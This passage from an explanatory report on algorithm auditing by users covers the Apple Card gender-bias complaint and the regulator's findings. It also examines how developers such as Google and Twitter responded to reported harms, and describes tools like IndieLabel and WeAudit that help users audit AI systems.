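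Communities with little public reach may see a harm clearly and still fail to get an audit started. In *About the Apple Card*, a statement on her own case, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) acknowledged that women and minorities had been "beating this drum loudly and publicly for years without this level of attention". She also felt guilty about her privilege when a manager who knew of her husband's posts raised her credit limit.

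The regulator's findings support her point. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) notes that the people who first complained generally had no trouble getting credit elsewhere. It also describes a problem for poorer borrowers. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, do not typically report repaid loans to credit agencies, but unpaid ones often appear in credit reports. Their customers can therefore damage their credit scores by not repaying, while repaying does little to improve them. A borrower could not have discovered this problem by comparing credit limits with a spouse, which was the subject of the Twitter thread.

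### The Apple Card complaint

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who could have one and how much they could borrow, although advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". People could apply on an iPhone and start spending within minutes.

On 7 November David Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where most of what spouses acquire during marriage legally belongs to both. Telford reports that the card's operators had refused to raise her limit although her credit score was higher than his. Customer service representatives told the couple there was no discrimination and referred to the algorithm. David Hansson answered that only what the algorithm did mattered, not what they intended.

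Four days later, Jamie Hansson added that she had held credit in the US for far longer than her husband, had never paid late, had no debts, and shared all her financial accounts with him. Apple Card representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and gave her no way to argue her case.

Dozens of people reported similar experiences. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. Goldman Sachs replied on 10 November that it did not base decisions on gender. It said it assessed each person's income and creditworthiness individually, so members of one family could get very different decisions.

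That reply did not rule out bias. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) cites research showing that a model can treat women more fairly if it takes gender into account, which US law forbids lenders to do. A model without gender as an input can still use information that differs between men and women, such as how many loans a person has held in their own name.

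### What the regulator did and found

US law recognises two forms of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment is the deliberate use of a protected characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) explains that intent is irrelevant to disparate impact because lenders have found it easy to hide discriminatory motives behind neutral-looking practices. Lenders may still offer different terms to people who differ in creditworthiness.

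The department looked for both forms. It reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and met representatives of both companies. It then analysed Goldman Sachs's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. To compare women and men with similar credit records, the department used regression, which estimates how several characteristics relate to an outcome at once.

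In March 2021 the department reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no policy of giving women lower limits and no unlawful disparate impact. At its request, Goldman Sachs also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The reasons included credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, and the department considered them all lawful.

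The department did criticise how the companies treated their customers. Federal law requires a lender to explain a refusal but not the size of a limit, so people with surprisingly low limits had no right to a reason. Goldman Sachs also made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. The department wrote that the bank had been under pressure to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for its decisions to surprise customers.

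Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period within days of the complaints and raised the credit limits of Jamie Hansson and Wozniak's wife to match their husbands'. Apple later explained on its website which data the bank used. In June 2020 the companies introduced a programme in which they told some rejected applicants how to qualify. Nearly 5,000 of the more than 70,000 people who enrolled had received a card by the time of the report.

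David Hansson originally complained that staff could not explain a decision and that women were being discriminated against. One customer's experience was enough to establish the first claim, and the department agreed that the inability to explain the decision was a failing. The second claim was about many customers, and his evidence could not establish it.

### Why two spouses could not settle the question

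Comparing spouses controls for less than it seems to, because lenders assess each person's own credit record even when a couple share a home and a bank account. The department found that spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other only one.

Jamie Hansson's account, if accurate, rules out some of the usual explanations for her lower credit limit, because she had a higher credit score than her husband, a longer US credit history and no late payments. But a lender can use its own scoring formula, weigh a mortgage or stated income differently, or work from a mistaken credit file. The department's report, which refers to her husband only as "the Consumer", does not explain why her limit was so much lower. Even if sex discrimination had caused the difference, one couple's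 case could not show how often it happened to others.

The similar stories that followed are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Suppose both spouses applied in 100,000 couples, 1% of the couples received limits that differed tenfold, and sex had no influence on which spouse got more. About 500 wives would then have a tenth of their husband's limit, more than enough to supply dozens of stories. About 500 husbands would have a tenth of their wife's limit, but they would have little reason to reply to a thread about discrimination against women.

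Users could have collected better evidence by asking couples to report both spouses' credit limits, regardless of whose was higher, along with their credit scores, incomes and debts. The department notes that an application affected a person's credit record only after they accepted an offer, so couples could have compared offers with little risk. This would have shown whether large gaps usually favoured husbands, but fully explaining those gaps would have required the bank's data.

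### What critics said of the regulator's test

David Hansson said the report read "like a press release from Goldman Sachs" and ignored the facts of his case, according to All Global News' *Apple Card Not Found to Violate Lending Laws, NYDFS Says* (2021). That article is a weak source, but the report does leave his wife's low credit limit unexplained.

The journalist Liz O'Sullivan, whom Li and colleagues quote, wrote in TechCrunch that the department's audit "fell far short of the standards held by modern algorithm auditors". She also had "no doubt" that the card's algorithm discriminated. That claim went beyond her evidence, since by her own account researchers had no access to the models or data.

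Her criticism of the method has more support. The report does not list the variables in the regression, give its estimates or state how large a gap would have counted as disparate impact. The last omission matters because lenders have no common standard. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of how financial institutions test for discrimination, found that they define disparate impact differently and use different thresholds for investigating it further.

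The department also doesn't explain in its report how it identified women, although Goldman Sachs said it did not collect applicants' gender. If the department guessed from first names and got one in ten wrong for each sex, the measured gap would be about a fifth smaller than the real one, assuming equal numbers of men and women. With so many applicants, errors on that scale would not have hidden a large gap. Outsiders cannot check any of these points because the report summarises the analysis without including the data.

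The test also had a more basic limitation, because it compared only women and men with equivalent credit records. Suppose a bank gives people with strong records $10,000 and people with weak records $2,000, and that 60% of men but only 40% of women have strong records. Men would then receive $6,800 on average and women $5,200, but a regression that accounts for credit records would show no difference. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reports that federal agencies consider tests with such controls more appropriate because the law lets lenders respond to risk. The department itself acknowledged that credit histories reflect past discrimination against women and minorities.

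Treating applicants with matching records the same way may not be fair either. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told Telford that women are better credit risks than men once income and other factors are taken into account. If he is right, a bank that gives men and women with matching records the same limit is underrating the women, and the department's test would not reveal it.

A test based on how loans turn out could detect biased pricing. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits a financial technology company with a profit-based method that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender makes more money on otherwise comparable loans to one group, it has probably charged that group more than its risk justified. According to the study, lenders could correct such errors by including race and gender in their risk models, but this would break fair lending law. The New York report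 mentions no comparison of repayment or profit.

*Bridging Research Gaps* disagrees, calling regression "sufficient" for the Apple Card's relatively simple lending decisions, based on the department's own account. A large, general penalty for women with the same credit records as men seems unlikely, but a subtler disadvantage remains possible. Later federal penalties against Apple and Goldman Sachs do not change this. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* attributes them to wrongful charges, mishandled disputes and damaged credit reports, not discrimination.

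Users depend on regulators to find harms of this kind, but in April 2025 President Trump told US federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to *Trump's Executive Order* by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which criticises the decision.

### When every user gets a different system

Chatbots and writing assistants that adapt to each user are harder to audit than a bank's decisions about its applicants, which a regulator can put into one table. The same request can produce different behaviour depending on who makes it and what they have said before. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* therefore argues that auditors should look for harm during each person's interaction with the product.

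The paper focuses on "experiential harms", which users can identify on their own and which cause them negative feelings. It disputes three assumptions that it attributes to existing audits: that auditors can define harms without observing real use, that members of a demographic group agree about what is harmful, and that harms stay the same over time. As an example of change over time, a user may at first appreciate recommendations for food from their own culture and later find them stereotyped.

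It is a position paper that relies on earlier studies and offers no new data. One study found that a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to people with names associated with women. Others found that personalisation can change a model's results on standard tests, and that circumstances affect whether people consider an ambiguous remark harmful. These findings make it plausible that audits without a user's history miss some harms, but the paper doesn't estimate how many. The film example suggests that researchers can find some of these harms by varying only the user's name.

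Developers might propose that a product learn what each user finds harmful, but according to the paper, this would burden some users more than others. People whose views match the product's defaults would have little to correct, while others would get more harmful responses and have to keep objecting. These users might also have to reveal more about their identity to get acceptable answers, and the product could then use that information to stereotype them.

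The paper proposes that products let users mark a harmful response when it occurs and explain the problem if they wish. These marks would directly affect later responses. Users could also adopt, change or reject descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences, which would be less work than writing their own. The product would keep disagreements visible instead of producing one official view for each group, and users could refuse personalisation altogether. The paper acknowledges that people may not trust a large company with such reports and that others may misuse the system.

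Marking a response could give users better answers, but it would not by itself show the public how common a harm is. If it changes what the user sees next, it may also remove the behaviour others want to examine. User audits also depend on users noticing the harm. If a chatbot consistently recommended lower salaries to women than to men, all of the women might still be satisfied with its advice.

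Personalisation also makes it harder for users to confirm one another's findings. Older recommendation systems mostly chose from a fixed set of items, so auditors could repeat a request and list the possible results. A personalised generative system makes some responses more likely for one user than for another, so two people who enter the same words are not running the same test.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, but only to the 5% of users who have a certain kind of history. The user who discovered it will almost certainly see it again within 20 tries. If 20 randomly chosen users each try once, there is a 67% chance that none of them will see it. More attempts by the same 20 people can lower that figure only to 36%, the chance that none of them has the relevant history. Readers may then dismiss a correct report as chance or fabrication.

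A user who finds a harmful answer could publish the history behind it, but that history may contain private information, and the user cannot safely shorten it without knowing which part influenced the answer. If the product allows it, they can test whether personalisation matters by switching off stored memory and repeating the request many times. A clear fall in harmful answers would suggest that the history contributed, but it would not show how many other users have a similar history.

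### Missed harms, false alarms and wrong causes

A user audit misses any harm that no user reports, such as the disadvantage to men in Twitter's image crops. Auditors can find such harms only by testing behaviour that users have not mentioned.

A false alarm is a report of a harm that does not exist. The clearest example is the suspicion that Twitter's software generally preferred men, since measurements showed the opposite. The Apple Card claim may be another, but the published evidence is too limited to be certain. An unproven claim, such as the one against Yelp, is not necessarily a false alarm.

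Users can also identify a real harm but mistake its cause. For example, Twitter's software often cropped red-carpet photographs to show women's bodies, but it was responding to logos and accessories, not to the bodies themselves as some users feared. A developer who accepted the users' explanation might have retrained the model on eye movements from a different group of viewers without fixing the problem with logos.

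### What nobody has counted

Nobody can calculate what share of harms users find or what share of their complaints are wrong, because no dataset records the audits that failed. The cases that Shen and colleagues and Li and colleagues collected had all attracted at least some attention.

To estimate the share of wrong complaints, researchers would need a random sample of everything users report, including posts with no replies and messages to customer support. They would then have to test each claim without knowing how much attention it had received. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Some claims would remain undecided for lack of data, as happened with Yelp, and researchers would have to report these separately.

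The share of harms that users find is harder to estimate, because it requires a count of the harms they missed. A separate team could audit the same products without seeing any complaints. If the team finds 30 harms and users had already reported 12 of them, the estimated detection rate for users is about 40%. This estimate would probably be too high, since both groups are more likely to notice obvious harms. Without access to company records and to people who don't use the products, the team would miss many of the same harms as the users.

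## How developers respond

Users can document a harm, but usually only the developer can change the system that caused it. The table orders seven kinds of response roughly by how much they change. Inviting scrutiny comes last because it lets outsiders look for harms that nobody has complained about yet, although it fixes nothing by itself.

| Response | Example | What happened to the problem |
|---|---|---|
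| Denial or silence | Amazon, over recommendations of products that people had used for suicide | Amazon kept selling the products |
| Explanation | Google, over image searches for Black teenagers | The explanation itself changed nothing |
| Apology | Portrait AI, over portraits that turned people of colour white | Users went on reporting it |
| Blocking one output | Google Photos, over the label "gorilla" | The label was still missing eight years later |
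| Adjusting the model | Google Translate, over gender stereotypes | Users found the same fault in a longer text a year later |
| Withdrawing a feature | Twitter's cropping and Gemini's images of people | Twitter kept most pictures uncropped, and Google relaunched its feature after six months |
| Inviting scrutiny | Twitter's bias bounty | Outsiders found further harms |

### Answers that leave the system alone

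Families objected when Amazon's software recommended products that people had used for suicide. Amazon replied that customer safety was a top concern, but it kept selling the products and said it was not responsible for how customers misused them (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024, *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*). Some parents of people who had died sued the company.

A developer's explanation for a biased result may be true without removing the harm. In 2016 people noticed that searching Google Images for "three black teenagers" brought up mugshots, while a similar search for white children mostly showed happy pictures. Google answered that its results reflect which pictures appear on the web and how people describe them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) accepts that the fault may lie with society, but says the results can still influence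 what people believe. Google also decides how to rank the pictures it finds, so its explanation did not settle whether it should have changed the ranking.

Companies often combine an apology with a small repair. In February 2026, Google sent a news alert that contained a racial slur, and users shared screenshots of it. The Root's *Google Sends Out News Alert With N-Word* (2026) reports that Google apologised, deleted the alert and promised to prevent a repeat. Google said that its systems had recognised a euphemism for the slur on several web pages and put the slur itself in the alert, and that its safety filters had failed to stop this. It added that the error did not involve AI. Portrait AI's users, by contrast, got an apology but no prompt repair.

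### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, then about two months old, had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, apologised on Twitter and passed the complaint to the Photos team. PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes* reports that he soon announced the team had removed the label and admitted that the recognition software still needed a lot of improvement.

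Two former employees later told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few pictures of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023).

The newspaper tested the app with 44 pictures. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the pictures included all of them. The only primates it could find were lemurs. Apple's app behaved in much the same way. It returned pictures for "gorilla" only if the word appeared in them, as in a picture of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Google confirmed that it had blocked the labels on purpose because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

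Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the "gorilla" label, "at least for a while". The argument for blocking it is that better training makes the error rarer but doesn't rule it out. If an app mislabels one picture of a person in ten million and receives a billion such pictures a year, it still produces about 100 insulting labels a year. Blocking the word prevents all of them, and few people need to search their photos for gorillas.

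But blocking a label does not make the model better at telling people from animals, and it prevents users from checking whether the model has improved. In the 2023 test, Google's separate image-search tool, Lens, did not name a gorilla but returned other photographs of gorillas as visual matches. This suggests that the technology could recognise the animal and that Google had chosen to withhold the label.

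The block therefore lasted at least until 2023, but it is unclear whether it is still in place in 2026. Google has since added a Gemini-based search feature to Photos, and *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports that users complain of inaccurate results. If a search for a gorilla now fails, the cause might be a block or poor search. Google still blocks some searches in the app. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found in August that both the new and older searches blocked words for cannabis, even in places where it is legal.

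Anyone could test for a primate block by searching a collection of ten pictures each of gorillas, chimpanzees, lemurs and kangaroos. If there is a block, the searches would probably find no gorillas or chimpanzees but many lemurs and kangaroos, whereas poor search should affect the results for all four animals.

Similar mistakes have appeared in other products. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes how Apple's app confused the writer's late grandmother, who was born in Ghana, with a dog. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-3, a model Google released for others to use, correctly described a portrait of an old man. The model described a proboscis monkey when the researchers turned the picture 90 degrees and a gorilla when they turned it upside down. These single examples don't establish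 an error rate, but they show why a company might hesitate to lift such a block.

### Changing the model

A developer's improvement may fix only part of a problem, as happened with Google Translate. Hungarian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the software has to choose between them when it translates into English, and its choices often followed stereotypes. In April 2020 Google announced a better method of offering both feminine and masculine translations when the original does not specify gender. In March 2021 users shared a Hungarian text that Google Translate had turned into a series of English statements, using "she" for being beautiful and washing dishes and "he" for being clever and going into politics. Google's method did not help with this text of many sentences, probably because it worked on one sentence at a time.

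Collecting more data can also cause harm. In 2019 Google wanted more pictures of people with dark skin to improve face recognition on its phones. According to The New York Times, Google's contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which company executives called "very disturbing".

Developers can sometimes fix a fault before anyone outside the company complains. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, years after the Photos incident, and that Google fixed the problem before release. The account rests on one unnamed source, but if it is right, Google had learned to test for this fault.

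### The Twitter bias bounty

Twitter had already begun to remove automatic cropping when it invited outsiders to look for more faults in the same model. Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, a contest modelled on the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and was open to anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Twitter supplied the saliency model and the cropping code, and a panel of four judges helped to review the entries.

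Twitter's bias bounty paid $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for third, according to Telangana Today's *Twitter introduces algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). The most innovative and most generalisable entries each earned $1,000, bringing the total to $7,000.

Twitter's staff found the scoring rules the hardest part to write. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the rules had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover many harms and methods. An entry by Anita Verő, a computer scientist at Cambridge, shows how they worked. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, estimated her own score in two steps:

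1. She added points for each kind of harm: 20 for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for damage to reputation. This gave 63 points.
2. She multiplied this by the sum of five factors: 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for the number of users affected, 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity. The factors add up to 6.3, so the total was 396.9.

Based on Verő's own estimates, one more harm worth 20 points would have added 126 to her score, while raising the justification factor by 0.5 would have added only 31.5. An entrant could therefore gain more by naming another kind of harm than by supplying better evidence, unless the judges rejected the claim. The judges may have scored her entry differently.

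Her experiment used photographs of homes and possessions from around the world, labelled by household income. For each of 31 subjects, she paired pictures from the poorest quarter of households with pictures from the richest. The software tended to favour poorer households' rooms and richer households' objects. She thought it was responding to clutter in the rooms and to shine, full shelves and logos among the objects. Her explanation about logos is consistent with what Prabhu and colleagues found in red-carpet photographs.

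The prizewinning entries covered more ground than the arguments of September 2020:

- The winner changed faces to see what raised their scores, and found a preference for slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones.
- The runner-up found that the model rarely gave the top score to a person with white hair in a group. This entry also examined group photos that included disabled people.
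- Third place went to a study of memes, in which the model favoured English text over Arabic.
- The most innovative entry found a preference for emojis with lighter skin.
- The most generalisable entry showed that people could avoid the cropping by adding a simple border to a picture.

Users had already explored some of these questions in 2020. They had tried people of different ages, as Tech Brew (2021) notes, and had found that previews favoured lighter-skinned cartoon characters. Comparing scripts and examining disability and body size went further beyond the public dispute. Twitter also received entries about veterans and religious groups. Twitter's summary gives no error rates, so readers cannot compare the size of these biases with the racial and gender gaps that Yee and colleagues measured. Several entries reported similar harms, which makes those findings more credible if the entrants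 worked separately.

Participants had only eight days and needed to run code or find someone who could, though Twitter says that some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. The contest gave outsiders direct access to the model and a reason to write up their results in full, both of which users had lacked in 2020. But the findings could do little to improve Twitter's own previews, because the company had already decided to move away from saliency cropping. Twitter said it would instead use the scoring rules in its internal risk assessments.

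In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril argues that the contest mostly showed how powerless regulators were. Twitter chose the model, the rules and the judges, and did not have to act on what entrants found.

Twitter's rules described the contest as a one-off. DeVrio and colleagues note that Elon Musk disbanded the company's AI ethics team after he took over. Users therefore lost the people inside Twitter most likely to act on reports of bias.

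Other organisations took up the idea. Bias Buccaneers planned a bounty with partners including Microsoft and Twitter, according to the public-sector innovation observatory OECD OPSI. Humane Intelligence later announced ten bounties over a year. For the first, which offered $10,000 in prizes, entrants had to build a model that predicts whether a prompt will lead a language model to give a factual, biased or misdirected answer. This programming task makes little use of what ordinary users know from experience. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, observed that no clear best practices for such programmes had emerged.

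### What practitioners say about user reports

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies about what happens when they involve users in auditing. The group included four user-experience researchers, two machine-learning specialists, product managers and a data scientist. In co-design sessions, 11 of them sketched an ideal audit report and revised two audit plans, one led by developers and the other by users.

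Finding the right people was the earliest obstacle. All 12 said their ways of recruiting were inadequate, and six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing relationships with users. A US company with few Asian employees, for example, struggled to find Japanese and Korean users who could judge its labels for the sea whose name Japan and Korea dispute. Another team could not decide how finely to divide its users. Five traits with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, more than any team can recruit for.

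Users also needed guidance, because some had misunderstood their task or left out details that the team needed. But guidance could also spoil the results. If a team asks whether an output is biased against women or Asian people, users may look only for the biases the team already had in mind. After one practitioner explained why the team had designed its product in a certain way, users gave more searching criticism and asked whether they wanted that kind of recommendation at all.

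The reports were hard to turn into decisions. A company can take the majority's answer in ordinary crowd work, but in an audit the one person out of 40 who objects may be the only one who recognises the harm. Practitioners also needed different evidence for different colleagues. One found that business managers responded more to users' bad experiences than to numbers. But all 12 said they needed clear figures to get changes made, and a product manager told one of them that reporting "a complex story" instead of a percentage was "distracting and counterproductive".

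Some obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the reports. Six participants worried about publicity. One recalled users who looked for the worst output they could find and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Eight said companies put some users' complaints ahead of others'. One said, "It's all about [the] yelling power of the users." At that participant's company, a concern from a large group at a major research institute would come before the same concern from one community-college user.

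A related problem affects groups that a company does not yet serve. Data scientists at one company wanted large-scale evidence before they approved research with a new community, but nobody could collect that evidence without the research.

These practitioners cared about fairness and had all tried to involve users, three of them on their own initiative. Companies without such employees probably find it even harder to act on users' reports.

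### What an engineer needs from a report

The co-design sessions covered what a report should contain, such as evidence, the severity of the problem and who is reporting it. A screenshot with the comment "this is racist" may be right, but it leaves an engineer to guess most of this. A useful report would include:

- the exact input and output, with the date, device, app version and relevant settings, so that someone else can repeat the test
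- how many times the user tried and how often the problem occurred
- a similar input that works correctly, which narrows down the cause
- what the user expected, why the result is harmful and to whom
- anything about the user's background that helps to explain the harm, if the user is willing to share it

Suppose a photo app shows a man's grandmother when he searches for "dog". An engineer would want to know whether this happens with all her pictures or only those in which she wears a headscarf, and whether other relatives appear too. If only one dark, blurred picture is affected, the problem may be how the app handles poor images. If the app makes the mistake with many pictures of Black people and few of white people, the team should check the app's training data.

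Tech Monitor reports advice that an organisation running a bounty needs a way to handle duplicate reports and claims it disputes, and should tell participants what it can change and by when. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, under which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it if the company misses a deadline. This would give the company time to fix the flaw while leaving users some leverage.

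### What users do when developers do not act

DeVrio and colleagues collected 96 cases in which people responded to harm from a system they did not control. They identified 169 responses and sorted them into nine types. They also distinguished three aims: protecting oneself or others, putting pressure on those in charge, and becoming better able to do either later.

| Type of response | Aim | Example |
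|---|---|---|
| Reducing a particular harm | Protect | TikTok users boosted videos they thought the app was suppressing |
| Taking legal action | Pressure | More than 600,000 Californians signed a privacy initiative |
| Investigating further | Strengthen | A person whom Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system had flagged asked for the data behind the score |
| Disabling a system | Protect, pressure | Chinese students unplugged face-recognition cameras |
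| Withholding data or work | Protect, pressure | Facebook users logged out for a week |
| Confusing a system | Protect, pressure | Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps together to raise fares |
| Complaining to those in power | Protect, pressure | YouTube creators appealed against lost advertising |
| Publicising the harm | Pressure, strengthen | Students protested against exam grades set by an algorithm |
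| Organising with others affected | Protect, strengthen | Booking.com guests warned each other in reviews |

The TikTok users tried to repair the results themselves by liking, sharing and commenting on videos about social justice in large numbers. Some creators whom the app seemed to favour lent their accounts to creators it seemed to suppress. Engagement can increase a video's reach whether or not the app has been suppressing it, so these efforts could help even if the users were wrong about suppression, and a boosted video's success does not prove that they were right. The efforts would not have helped creators whom nobody knew to support.

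Johanna Burai took a similar approach with Google after seeing only light-skinned hands in image searches. She built a website and ran a media campaign that led others to link to it, which raised its position in the results. Both repairs worked through the ranking system and depended on continued effort or on the company not changing its rules. Booking.com guests were more limited because they could not give a score below the site's minimum.

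Pressure sometimes achieved more, as when the authorities replaced the exam grades with grades from teachers after protests in several countries. DeVrio and colleagues collected examples of what people have tried, but they did not try to rate how well each type of response works.

### Severity or publicity

Companies might act because a harm is serious or because public criticism hurts them. Either reason could explain Google's response in the Google Photos case, since the label was deeply insulting and the complaint spread widely. The "risk of harm" in Google's statement could likewise mean harm to Black users or to Google's reputation. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer-vision researcher at Rice University, suspected that Google meant its reputation.

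Neither severity nor publicity guarantees a change, as the complaint against Amazon shows. It concerned people's deaths and attracted lawsuits and press coverage. Amazon would have had to stop selling products, whereas Google could remove the gorilla label at almost no cost. The cost of the remedy may therefore matter as much as the pressure. *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* reports that in March 2026 Google promised an easy way to return to the older Photos search after users complained about the Gemini version. The problem was an annoyance rather than a serious harm, but it affected many customers, and Google still had the old search.

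The interviews by Deng and colleagues support the publicity explanation more directly. Participants said that loud or prestigious complainants got priority, and one worked at a company that had started involving users after bad press. The Nest camera is the best counterexample, since Google acted without any public complaint, although the company may have been thinking of the headlines from 2015.

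Publicity seems to affect how fast a company acts more than how thoroughly. Google removed its label quickly, but eight years later, when few people were still asking, users had seen no sign of a deeper repair. Public pressure gives a developer a strong reason to stop the visible output, but less reason to spend years fixing its cause.

The known cases cannot show how much each factor matters, because outsiders rarely hear about harms that companies fix quietly after private complaints. A company could investigate this with its own records by asking outsiders to rate the severity of several hundred past complaints, without telling them how much attention each had received or what the company did. It could then compare public complaints with equally serious private ones to see how long each took to resolve and whether the fault came back.

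## Tools that organise user audits

In everyday audits, users often see too few outputs, have nothing to compare them with, don't combine their results, or write reports that lack the details practitioners told Deng and colleagues they needed. Since 2022, researchers have built tools to address each of these problems. IndieLabel extends one person's ratings to thousands of outputs, and MIRAGE and Vipera help users compare pictures. WeAudit adds discussion and structured reports, and a newer system uses AI agents to find faults and combine reports. Evaluations of these tools mostly measured what people found with them, not whether developers then changed their products.

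### IndieLabel and the problem of too few examples

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built IndieLabel so that people without technical training could audit a model that scores how toxic online comments are. They tested it on Perspective API, whose scores publishers use to send comments to a human moderator or reject them automatically. To compare such a model with their own opinions, users would normally have to rate thousands of comments. With IndieLabel they rate about 20, as Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes:

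1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and nontoxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model that predicts how this user would rate the rest.
3. The user picks a topic or defines one with keywords, and a chart shows where the predicted ratings differ from Perspective API's.
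4. The user reads some of the comments, selects examples and explains in a report what the model got wrong.

The prediction step uses collaborative filtering, a technique also common in film recommendations. It assumes that people who have agreed so far will agree again. Lam and colleagues applied it to the toxicity model's own training data, in which each person's ratings are still separate. In this invented example, 0 means not at all toxic and 4 means extremely toxic:

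| | Comment A | Comment B | Comment C | Comment D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 0 | 3 | 1 | not rated |
| Earlier rater 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Earlier rater 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Across comments A to C, the new user differs from rater 1 by 1 point in total and from rater 2 by 7 points. If each rater's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + difference), rater 1 gets 1/2 and rater 2 gets 1/8. The predicted rating for comment D is then:

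(1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 4) ÷ (1/2 + 1/8) = 1.6

Suppose the toxicity model scores comment D at 3.4 on the same scale, and anything above 2 counts as toxic. The tool would show D as a comment that the model flags but the user would not. IndieLabel trains a model on many people's ratings instead of using this simple formula, but the principle is the same.

But the user never rated comment D and might consider it extremely toxic for a reason that the first three ratings didn't reveal. Such errors are probably most common for people whose views differ from those of everyone in the training data, and these people may have the most to add to an audit.

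Even fairly accurate predictions can produce a misleading list of disagreements. Suppose a user disagrees with the toxicity model about 500 of 10,000 comments, and the tool correctly predicts 90% of the time whether the user would call a comment toxic. It will find 450 of those disagreements but also list 950 comments on which the user and the model agree. About two-thirds of the 1,400 listed comments would be there because of prediction errors.

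Users read comments before adding them to a report, so the examples they choose can reflect their real opinions. The chart has no similar safeguard, but a user could check it by rating 30 randomly chosen comments from the list of disagreements and reporting how many of the disagreements their ratings confirmed.

In the evaluation, 17 non-technical participants independently found problems that experts had already reported. They also raised less familiar ones, such as the model missing veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagging slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. Stanford HAI adds that the model flagged too many comments about sensitive topics such as race and sexual assault.

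Participants disagreed about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected to it only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it banned from their community altogether. No single rule can satisfy both groups, so a developer has to choose between them. IndieLabel can show how one person's judgements differ from the model's, but it can't determine whose judgement the developer should follow.

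### Comparing and discussing generated pictures

MIRAGE addresses the lack of comparison between image models. As Maldaner and colleagues describe it, a user enters a prompt, examines pictures from one model, and then sees pictures from four models side by side. The user's answers to questions along the way become part of an audit report. In *Seeing Twice*, Maldaner and Deng (2025) tested this approach with 15 people. Participants began to describe the models as having "personalities", such as cartoonish or saturated, and used these impressions to predict what each model would produce next.

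The study suggests that comparison can speed up the discovery of bias. But participants saw the single model first, so they may have noticed more later partly because they had practised or seen more pictures. Comparing models can also hide a bias they all share, because if all four generate only young brides, none stands out.

WeAudit helps users compare prompts, and discuss and report what they find. Before building it, its designers watched 11 people test an image generator. One participant asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects shown with the man, and then specified that he was in the US or in Africa. All 11 found side-by-side comparison helpful for this kind of testing.

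The system has two connected loops. In the investigate loop, users explore prompts and inspect the pictures. In the deliberate loop, they reflect on possible harms, write reports, discuss them and check each other's findings. Users can return from discussion to testing. To do the same from a scattered Twitter thread, they would have to piece together the earlier results.

Over three weeks, 45 people used *WeAudit* to audit Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model. WeAudit's designers then showed data and reports from the study to ten practitioners who worked on generative AI. The practitioners found the results useful and could imagine adding the system to their existing evaluations. This is encouraging evidence about the reports, but much weaker than if practitioners had used the system to fix a fault. The evaluation also covered the system as a whole, so it can't show how much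 the comparison, the discussion or the report form contributed.

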